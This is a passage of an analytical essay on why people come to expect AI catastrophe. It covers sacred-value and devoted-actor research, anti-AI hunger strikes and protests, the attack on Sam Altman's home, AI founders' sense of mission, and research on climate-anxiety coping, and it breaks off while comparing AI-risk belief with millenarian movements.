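| Israeli settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Palestinian students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
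| Palestinian refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Much as an economist would expect, people without a sacred value were less angry and less supportive of violence when the deal included a benefit. The benefit made the moral absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Among these absolutists, a symbolic concession instead cut the settlers' odds of strongly supporting violence by about three quarters and roughly halved the refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Participants did not think the concession made the deal any more likely to work, so its practical value probably does not explain the change.

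Earlier experiments, mostly with North American students, had found that people gave up supposedly sacred values fairly easily, and some psychologists concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred". The settlers and refugees had their own homes at stake, which makes their answers harder to dismiss. But the offer of a billion dollars a year was hypothetical, and a person who rejects money in a survey might behave differently in a real negotiation.

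### Fighters on the front line in Iraq

Gómez and Atran (2017) applied the model to combatants. In early 2016, they and their colleagues interviewed 56 men who had fought Islamic State in the battle for Kudilah, a village in northern Iraq. They had planned to interview 20 from each of three forces, but some of the intended participants were wounded or dead before the researchers could reach them.

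The researchers asked the fighters which of five things they would do for a sacred value: die, let their families suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. Fighters in the Peshmerga, the Kurdish regional force, accepted 2.6 of the five on average, compared with 1.8 for Kurds in the Iraqi army and 1.7 for Sunni Arab militiamen. The fighters also had to choose between their values and the groups they were fused with, and 59% put at least one value ahead of their own family. Those who did were willing to make more sacrifices.

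The team also ran 14 online studies with 6,649 people in Spain. In one, more than 77% of participants chose family over their sacred value. In another, with 816 people, the researchers reminded some participants of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Among those reminded, people who were fused with Spain and held democracy sacred were the most willing to make sacrifices, as the model predicts. But the effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation that other factors had not already explained.

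The interviews in Iraq are a weaker test of the model than they appear. Every fighter was fused with a group and held a sacred value, so Gómez and Atran could not compare them with fighters who lacked one or both. The measures also overlap, since a man who puts his cause before his family has nearly said that he would let his family suffer for it. Some of the link between that choice and willingness to sacrifice may come from asking almost the same question twice.

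*Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* (Sheikh, Gómez and Atran, 2016) also supports the combination. It reports two studies, one of them with 260 Moroccans from areas with a history of militancy. The group has since reported 31 studies of the will to fight, with nearly 12,000 people in nine countries. That makes a fluke unlikely, but the same few researchers did much of this work, so a replication by a team with no stake in the model would be more persuasive. Researchers also disagree about which part of the combination matters more. A study of Libyan rebels had emphasised fusion with close comrades, but Gómez and Atran objected that it had not measured the rebels' values.

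### Hunger strikes and blockades

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike over the threat AI could pose to human existence (The San Francisco Standard, *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, 2025). Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026), although Anthropic had not stopped developing AI.

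Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she threw them out because they wanted to break the law. In December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

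Other protesters followed in 2026. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before the authorities removed them (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). The same month, Wynd Kaufmyn, 69, reported to jail to serve 14 days for her part in a protest (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside the company, and police arrested four who had blocked the entrance (The San Francisco Focal, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026).

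Researchers in the Spanish studies asked participants about sacrifices that included going to jail, and these protesters went to jail or risked it. That shows strong commitment, but not that it was unconditional. Nobody seems to have asked them what they would accept in exchange for giving up their demands, or shown them the overlapping circles. Reichstadter seems to have been willing to make sacrifices before he became interested in AI, and fear of AI may have given him a new cause. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to defend abortion rights.

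The latest hunger striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, has set unusually clear limits. He began fasting outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) reported on him in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. He wants Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. They include a treaty halting AI development, a warning on every Anthropic product headed "AI might kill everyone", and his health falling below limits he has set. He would also stop if he found a better use of his time.

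A person who ignored costs and benefits would have no reason to include that last condition. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that Callender also reasoned that having to fast for more than 40 days would be bad press for Anthropic. He may be wrong about what a fast can achieve. One effective altruist said the 2025 strike would mostly attract people who already agreed. But they can only disagree about tactics in this way if Callender cares whether the fast works.

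However, Callender's conditions apply to the fast and not necessarily to the cause. If Anthropic put the warning on its products, he would take the same demand to OpenAI. The warning resembles the symbolic concessions in the study by Ginges and colleagues, because Anthropic would publicly admit what its critics say without having to stop anything. His list doesn't show whether he wants the warning because it would inform millions of users or because the admission itself matters to him.

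### Threats and violence

In November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Goldman reports that he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both him and Reichstadter in 2025. If the allegations are true, Kirchner put the cause before the group, as many of the fighters in Iraq said they would. But he may have fallen out with his colleagues for ordinary reasons, and how close he had felt to them is unknown.

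On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, setting fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who had allegedly then gone to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the authorities say he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and had written about "our impending extinction". He has been charged with attempted murder.

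Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose". Her claim is close to the purpose hypothesis, but it concerns what belief leads people to do. The public evidence about Moreno-Gama doesn't show what he was looking for. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. The name alludes to a holy war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, so it may mean he saw his cause as sacred, though people also choose usernames as jokes.

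There is even less sign of fusion with a group. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years, attended no events and had no role. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him, but these details do not suggest someone whose identity had merged with either. He could have felt fused with humanity, or with an imagined resistance. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police have also looked for a possible accomplice, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about his mental health came out at a hearing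 in July. Either could change how people understand the case.

PauseAI forbids violence, rejects lawbreaking and bans people who break these rules. It argues that without peaceful groups, desperate people would act alone with nobody to restrain them. The devoted-actor model gives this argument some support, because what fused people do should depend on what their group holds sacred. If the group holds nonviolence sacred, fusion might lead members to go to jail or on hunger strike but keep them from attacking anyone. The Zizians are an example of how a small group with different rules can turn out badly.

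Drastic action remains rare. Pho describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their readiness to take drastic measures. Ginges and Atran likewise observe that sacred causes usually move only a small part of a population to violence. Believing that extinction is close is therefore not enough by itself to make people abandon every limit.

### Refusing to trade and refusing to change one's mind

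The devoted-actor model describes what people will do for a value, not how they judge probabilities. Suppose Priya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% but would not work for an AI company at any salary, while her colleague Tom puts it at 90% but would take the job if his rent went up. Priya is more devoted, though she is much less convinced of the danger. If somebody found a reliable way to control AI, she could lower her estimate to almost zero and no longer need to act. She could still refuse to trade humanity's survival for any amount of money.

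The usual question about trade-offs works badly for extinction. A refugee who gave up the right of return could spend the money, but nobody could spend a payment for letting humanity die, so even people with no interest in AI would refuse it. Researchers would learn more by asking about a demand that campaigners could sensibly give up. They could propose letting one company keep training more powerful AI if it paid for safety research, then raise the payment from $1 billion to $50 billion. As the sum grows, campaigners who strongly prefer a ban should become less hostile, while those who hold the ban sacred should become angrier. Refusal alone would not distinguish the two groups, because someone might refuse after calculating that the company would kill everyone before the research was finished.

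To find out whether the *belief* is unconditional, researchers would have to ask people what evidence would lower their estimate of the danger, and by how much. They could then check whether people kept to their answers when such evidence appeared. Callender has already given a partial answer. One of his eight conditions is that somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents decide, which suggests that a theoretical advance could change his view of the danger, or at least of what to do about it. But he would have to judge whether a framework was credible, and after weeks without food he might be very hard to convince.

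## Do the people building advanced AI get a sense of purpose from it too?

Callender fasted outside Anthropic, whose own founders have warned that AI could kill everyone. At least four of the seven, including Dario Amodei, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Andrew Ng struggled to understand, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). They build AI anyway, and they too describe this as a decisive moment in history. If a wish to matter can lead people to believe in AI catastrophe, perhaps it can also lead developers to believe that their AI will save everyone.

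### How the builders describe their work

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. In the longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would receive startup-like pay. In an email a month later, also published by Internal Tech Emails, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment".

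OpenAI launched that December. In September 2017 one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and Altman that their recent discussions were the "highest stakes conversation" he and his co-founder Greg Brockman had ever taken part in, as Internal Tech Emails shows. The two men also shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tech Emails. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.)

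These emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than a speech would be, because the founders didn't write them for the public. But Altman was writing to a possible donor. In February 2016 he asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, and he may have thought Musk would pay for a historic mission. Musk also helped with hiring, and *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman later called him a "talent magnet" in OpenAI's early days. Even a diary may not show what someone wanted. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal for a lawsuit, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of quoting it out of context.

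Public statements are weaker evidence, because companies use them to recruit staff and raise money. Hassabis used to describe DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Amodei has compared the AI he expects to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". On the website for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic called AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and said it could bring cures for major diseases within reach. On the same page, Anthropic told investors that it had taken in $17 billion in three months.

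In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought Anthropic's prospectus tried to "claim Big Mission" while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. The founders' voting rights, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), are more informative than the language about mission. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but carries no right to profits. They evidently wanted control as well as money, though people who love power would want control as much as people who feel responsible for humanity.

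### Hopes older than the companies

Writers on AI had grand hopes for it long before it was worth trillions of dollars. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found that popular science books about robotics and AI share three ideas with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end times: people feel alienated from the world as it is, a perfect new world is coming, and people will receive purified bodies to live in it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promoted a version in which people would copy their minds into machines and live forever. Geraci also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers for a 2010 book with the same title.

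His work makes it harder to argue that AI companies invented the sense of mission to sell shares. It doesn't show how many engineers felt that sense of mission, because he was writing about people who promoted these hopes, and promises of immortality probably sell more books than promises of efficient factories. The hopes he describes are also mostly about escaping the limits of the body. Someone can want to live forever without caring who builds the machine, so his findings fit a fear of death at least as well as a wish to be a hero.

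Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, offer its builders a more heroic role. In a manifesto published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is a form of murder. By that standard, an engineer who speeds up AI development is saving lives. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so he benefits financially from promoting this view, whether or not he also finds it inspiring.

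Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, wrote with a co-author in 2022 that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". They meant a supposed tendency in physics towards larger and cleverer civilisations that use more energy. Geraci had noticed something similar in the early 2000s. He told Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse* that writers on AI had replaced God in the story with "cosmic science laws".

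### Building it first because it is dangerous

Some builders believe in both the danger and the mission. Musk said in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (quoted in Book, *Deus Ex Machina*, 2018), and a year later he helped found OpenAI. Anthropic has explained this position in the most detail. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's AI model should behave, says that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and that building it is "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave that position to others.

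Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds the technical argument that some dangers may appear only in systems nearly as capable as people, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who refuse to build such models would therefore be unable to study the problem closely enough. Anthropic admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, since safety research could also speed up the release of dangerous systems.

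The weakest step is the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. It may be true, but each company that acts on it brings more money and talent into the race, which makes it easier for the next company to make the same claim. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build it first. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders, who started the company in 2021, had left OpenAI largely because they didn't trust its leaders with such a powerful technology, though some former employees said that personal conflicts also played a part. The argument also sets no minimum standard of care, because a company need only be more careful than its worst rival to conclude that it should go first.

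*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the effective altruism forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. The critic advises people thinking of joining Anthropic to treat it as an ordinary AI company in a race.

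This position gives its believers an unusually good role, because they both understand the danger and can prevent it. It also lets someone who is frightened of AI keep a fascinating and very well-paid job. Yudkowsky's old rule about distrusting the feeling that everyone would benefit if you took charge seems to apply, as does the LessWrong critic's worry about companies that each claim to be saving the world. But a convenient belief can be true, and Anthropic raised the suspicion itself in 2023, when it wrote that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so", and that its own work might have biased it.

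### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of well-known scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and is trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it and was also behind the earlier statement on extinction that Anthropic's founders had signed.

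Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists three charges that the Center made alongside the statement: that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge, since he says the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI.

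Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the signatories recognised the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is close to the purpose hypothesis, except that someone who warns about AI is applying it to the people who build AI.

More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, but also Verdon, who wants AI developed faster, and Pinker, who finds the story in *AI 2027* hard to believe. They could all sign because the statement reports Anthropic's warning about losing control of AI without endorsing it. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and of seeking self-serving regulation, and an accelerationist might care only about the second accusation. The number of signatures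 is therefore weak evidence of how many people expect a catastrophe.

A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic was trying to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on the first day of trading, Amodei called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared the company to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90 and spends the rest of the effort on building the car properly. His critics would say that he also chose to build advanced AI in the first place.

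### The same wish, opposite beliefs

Suppose Wendy has a friend from university, Nadia, who is just as bored and wants to matter just as much. In the week that Wendy reads *AI 2027*, Nadia reads an essay about AI curing cancer. Wendy moves to Berkeley to prevent a catastrophe, and Nadia joins an AI company to end disease. The wish to matter can't explain why one expects death and the other expects cures, because both women have it equally. At most it explains their shared belief that AI will soon change everything, since neither would have a historic role if AI turned out to be only a minor improvement on existing software.

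A critic who uses this motive to dismiss Wendy should therefore be equally suspicious of Nadia, or explain what else led Wendy to expect the worst. In the 3N model, the other influences are the narrative and the network. Wendy met people who admire those who prevent disasters, while Nadia met people who admire inventors.

This symmetry doesn't fully protect people who warn of AI doom. Only an extremely powerful technology could kill everyone, so if the wish to matter leads people to exaggerate how powerful AI will be, it also leads them to exaggerate the chance of catastrophe. The same exaggeration would inflate Nadia's hopes.

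People who change sides offer a rough test of the symmetry argument. When Yudkowsky helped found his institute in 2000, he wanted to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible, and only later decided that it would probably be lethal. Coxon went from doing research at Anthropic to speaking at the protest outside it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, now sets safety standards for AI companies and told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". All three still thought AI was momentous, as we would expect if the symmetry argument were right.

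But this pattern has a simpler explanation. People who work on AI may have good reasons to think it is powerful but much less evidence about whether anyone can control it, so they change their minds about control. Journalists also hear about researchers who resign with a warning, but not about those who leave after deciding that AI is overrated.

The wish to matter may be less neutral once people have a job. In 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities and what it could contribute in each:

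| How hard it is to make advanced AI safe | What Anthropic thought it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Easy: existing methods are largely enough | Faster benefits and fewer everyday harms, with much less at stake in anything it does |
| Hard: catastrophe is possible, but enough work can prevent it | Finding safe ways to train powerful AI and spreading them |
| Impossible: nobody can control an AI much cleverer than people | Evidence of the danger, and a warning to stop |

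Anthropic thought safety research would probably make the most difference in the middle case, where AI is dangerous but careful engineers can fix it. An employee who wants to matter therefore has a motive to believe in that case. A campaigner for a ban matters most if the problem is impossible to solve, and an accelerationist matters most if it is easy, because delay is then the main threat to lives. So the same wish to matter could push their views further apart. Employees also have an innocent reason to concentrate on the middle case, since it makes sense to prepare for the situation in which your work would help, even if you think another is more likely.

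One could look for this effect among people who applied to both AI companies and campaign groups but received an offer from only one. If they gave similar answers when they applied, but two years later those hired by companies thought the problem was hard and those hired by campaign groups thought it was impossible, their jobs probably changed their beliefs. But the two groups would also have had different colleagues and seen different evidence, so a wish to matter would be only one possible cause.

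Sceptics can gain significance too. Someone who thinks both Wendy and Nadia have fallen for hype can feel more sensible than the people around them, and may attract a large audience. This weakens the claim that wanting to matter makes people more inclined to believe AI is momentous. But debunking a belief brings significance only when many people hold it. In 2005 hardly anyone had heard of AI doom, so refuting it would have earned little recognition, while the few who believed in it could already think of themselves as trying to save the world.

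## Does expecting catastrophe give people meaning or distress?

Many people who work on AI risk say they feel guilty and exhausted, even though they think they are helping to save the world. Psychologists have studied this mixture of purpose and distress for longer in young people worried about climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than half agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

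### Three ways of living with a threat

The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala surveyed 293 twelve-year-olds for *How do children cope with global climate change* (2012) and identified three ways of coping. Problem-focused coping means trying to act on the threat, such as by finding out how a child can help. Emotion-focused coping means getting rid of the bad feelings, which these children did by telling themselves that the problem was exaggerated or did not concern Sweden. Meaning-focused coping means accepting that the threat is real but drawing on one's beliefs and values to find hope or purpose in facing it. Earlier researchers had noticed meaning-focused coping in people caring for a dying partner, who have to keep going although they cannot remove the problem.

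The table gives the correlations Ojala found between each way of coping and other things about the children.

| | Problem-focused | Meaning-focused | Emotion-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentally friendly behaviour | 0.70 | 0.29 | -0.38 |
| Sense of purpose in life | 0.31 | 0.13 | No clear link |
| Feeling anxious or low | 0.19 | -0.12 | -0.16 |
| Satisfaction with life | No clear link | 0.22 | No clear link |

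In a study by Ojala, children who tried to do something about climate change had a stronger sense of purpose but also felt worse. Worry about the climate seems to explain why they felt worse, because the difference almost disappeared once Ojala accounted for how much each child worried. Ojala could not tell whether trying to do something made children worry or worry led them to try.

The name "meaning-focused" is a little misleading here, because children scored highly on this kind of coping if they trusted politicians, scientists and environmental organisations to deal with climate change. Such trust is nearly the opposite of heroic responsibility, under which nobody can leave the job to others. Wendy's move to Berkeley is problem-focused coping. If adults who fear AI resemble Swedish children who fear climate change, which is far from certain, her new job should give her a purpose without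 making her calmer.

Purpose did seem to protect some of the children. Among those who did a lot of problem-focused coping, children with a stronger sense of purpose felt less anxious and low, but among those who did little, they felt worse. Ojala thought the second result might be a fluke, and the whole pattern explained only about 1% of the differences in mood. But the pattern is what we would expect if caring about a problem is painful for people who do nothing about it.

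*Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013) found the same three ways of coping in 321 older teenagers. *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change* (Ojala and Bengtsson, 2019), a study of 705 other young people, again found that problem-focused and meaning-focused coping were both associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour, and playing down the problem with less.

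*Climate-change worry among two cohorts of late adolescents* (Wullenkord and Ojala, 2023) separated worry about the wider world from worry about oneself and loved ones. Behaviour was more strongly linked to worry about the world, and poor well-being to personal worry. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years can hardly worry about the world without also worrying about themselves and the people they love.

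### Whether worried people act, and whether acting helps

Climate anxiety seems to go with action more often than with paralysis. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (2026), a British survey, found that people concerned about climate change were more likely to feel anxious about it and, in turn, to take action. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* (2025) found that more anxious people were slightly more confident that they could cut their own emissions, which would be surprising if fear had paralysed them.

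Acting doesn't reliably make people feel better, though. A doctoral thesis described in University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* included studies of between 650 and 3,000 participants and followed some teenagers for up to three years. It concluded that environmentally friendly behaviour alone can increase distress, because no individual can solve climate change. It recommended strengthening young people's hope and their trust in what communities can do together. *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, a Polish study, cites research suggesting that collective action can reduce distress and give people a sense of purpose, whereas acting alone may increase distress.

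Feeling able to help has no simple relationship with anxiety either. *Scoping review* (2026), which summarises research on climate anxiety in young people, lists three studies in which people with more hope or a greater sense of agency were more anxious, and two in which pessimists or people with less confidence in themselves were more anxious. Most researchers have measured distress and action at the same time. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* points out that this leaves it unclear whether distress leads to action, action to distress, or both.

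### People with a role in preventing catastrophe

The best evidence about people who work on AI risk comes from a survey of people working on extinction risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking.org, ran the survey and described it in an interview recorded in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers with a large social impact. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had experienced burnout, 56% felt guilty and 54% felt anxious. Fewer reported hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). Almost half had considered cutting back or leaving because of such problems.

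The survey was small, and people who were struggling may have been keener to answer it. It also included people whose work has nothing to do with human extinction. One effective altruist compared the results with figures an AI model had found for early-career academics, and saw similar rates of depression and of people thinking about leaving. They suggested that long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status might explain much of the distress, and that the unusual importance of the work was a more flattering explanation. Another replied that academia is notorious for poor mental health, so matching it is hardly reassuring. Both points are fair, and without a comparison group, the survey can't show how much of the distress comes from expecting a catastrophe.

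The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said that at first she felt a "high" when she became convinced that extinction risks were real. She thought she had learned something important and could work on a problem that few people took seriously. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that this was fairly common, and that a constant, low-level sense of emergency often followed. Greenberg was not surprised. He said that special knowledge about the fate of the world is very attractive, and that it can also give people meaning and connect them to a community. Critics say similar things about AI doomers, but these accounts come from people who take the danger seriously.

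Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health didn't let them answer that it had helped. But people who felt worse after starting may have left the field before the survey, so these responses don't show that the work would help most people.

Rodriguez copes by concentrating on the possible futures in which her work could matter. If the problem is impossible to solve, or was never real, she cannot help, so she lets herself feel sad about the hopeless cases and acts as if she is in one where she can play a part. This is meaning-focused coping in the full sense, because she finds meaning in her part without persuading herself that the danger is small. (It would become a mistake if she slipped from acting as if the problem could be solved to believing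 that it probably could.)

### People who believe but have no role

Far more people fear AI than work on making it safe. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that PauseAI called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. In a September 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity.

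Some people without a role in AI safety are distressed. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that therapists are seeing more clients who are anxious about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said these included clients who do not work in technology. A LessWrong commenter on *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* mentioned psychological problems among people who know about the danger but cannot help. Another person in the community said thinking about AI safety outside the San Francisco Bay Area was "crazymaking" because so few people elsewhere understand. The same person advised anyone without a job in the field to contact their representatives every month or two and otherwise try not to think about it.

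These are anecdotes, and therapists mostly meet people who are suffering. Most of the 63% probably feel neither much dread nor much purpose. Surveys of "AI anxiety" don't help much, because they often measure other fears. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23 of 28 students rated their stress about AI and their careers at 4 or higher out of 7, but 4 is the midpoint, and a student can worry about finding a job without expecting a catastrophe.

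*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* measured both AI anxiety and a sense of purpose in 3,270 adults in January 2025. Average anxiety was highest among groups such as older adults, retired people and people with little education, whereas the purpose hypothesis usually describes ambitious young graduates. But the survey asked how AI might change people's own lives, so fear of extinction may follow a different pattern.

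### Does the purpose come before the belief?

If purpose is a way of living with a threat people have already accepted, it should grow as they become more involved, and among people who think the danger is equally great, their sense of purpose should vary with what they do about it. If a wish for purpose led them to the belief, they should have had that wish before they came to believe in the threat.

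The available evidence fits the first explanation better. Rodriguez said her high came when she was convinced, and some of Greenberg's respondents felt better only when they began work. Mike Blume, the programmer who once got out of bed for the sake of the universe, started doing so after he joined the rationalist community. People who believe catastrophe is coming but cannot help prevent it mostly describe dread. If expecting extinction were enough to make life meaningful, Colin, who sells insurance, should get as much meaning from it as Wendy does.

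But this evidence is about when people *feel* purpose, and both explanations predict that they will feel it after they believe. Even someone who believed because they wanted purpose would feel it only afterward. To rule out the second explanation, we would need to know what people wanted before they encountered the argument. The experiments by Kaslon and colleagues are slight evidence that a lack of meaning can come before belief. Rodriguez's high is also ambiguous. If it began while she was still making up her mind, it could have made her less eager to find flaws in the argument.

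A sense of purpose that develops after someone comes to believe in a catastrophe can still help sustain the belief. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against a frightening thought. Greenberg considers this unhelpful for people who fear a catastrophe, because they have usually thought about the evidence at length. Leaving out the exercise is sensible for a therapist who knows nothing about AI, but it makes therapy unlikely to reveal whether a client's need for purpose is distorting their judgement of the evidence.

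Training programmes in AI safety could help separate coping from motivated belief, because the most selective ones reject most of their applicants. Researchers could record how much applicants want meaning and how likely they think catastrophe is, then follow those narrowly accepted and those narrowly rejected. If the accepted applicants later felt more purpose but both groups still gave the same estimates, purpose would look like a way of coping. If the rejected applicants lowered their estimates more, having a role might help sustain the belief. The accepted applicants would also have learned more about AI, so researchers would need to check whether that explained the difference.

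### Can a belief be rewarding if it makes people miserable?

Many believers would say that comfort cannot be why they believe in AI catastrophe, because the belief makes them miserable. This is a good objection to the claim that believing in AI doom is soothing, but a weaker one to the claim that it makes people feel important, because feeling important can be unpleasant.

Rodriguez says her guilt about not working more comes partly from a feeling that she is special and might be one of the few people who can make a difference, which she calls "a bit of a saviour complex". Greenberg said that people who think they can't affect the outcome may feel they are off the hook. Believing that one's weekends matter can therefore make one feel guilty about taking them off. He also thought people might compete over who could work themselves hardest if they believed their community would admire it, so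 exhaustion could bring a kind of status.

Among the children in Ojala's study, sense of purpose had no significant correlation with how anxious or low they felt, which also suggests that purpose and misery can coexist.

Only some distress makes people feel important. Someone who feels guilty for resting must think their work matters, but someone who feels hopeless may think nothing they do will help. Guilt was about twice as common as hopelessness in Greenberg's survey, as we would expect if people in these jobs feel that a lot depends on them. But overworked nurses and teachers also feel guilty, without believing they are saving the world.

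The idea that suffering can be meaningful is useless if people use it to explain every believer, claiming that the calm ones find comfort and the miserable ones enjoy martyrdom. It should at least predict that people will suffer more willingly when it gives them a role or earns them respect. Someone who lies awake worrying about AI, tells nobody and does nothing about it gets neither. If many such people keep believing for years, something other than purpose must be sustaining their belief.

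## How well does the comparison with apocalyptic movements fit AI risk?

Dorothy Martin's followers expected a flood. Many critics think Wendy's expectation of a superintelligent AI is another version of the same old story, with a computer in the place of God. If they are right, we should be able to learn a lot about people who fear AI from research on apocalyptic sects.

The historian Frederic Baumgartner defined millennialism as the belief in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) quotes this definition and adds that "millenarian" usually refers to versions in which disaster comes before the new world. Millenarian movements tend to share the five features in this table.

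| Feature | People who expect an AI catastrophe | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The end is near | Many expect it within years or decades | Good |
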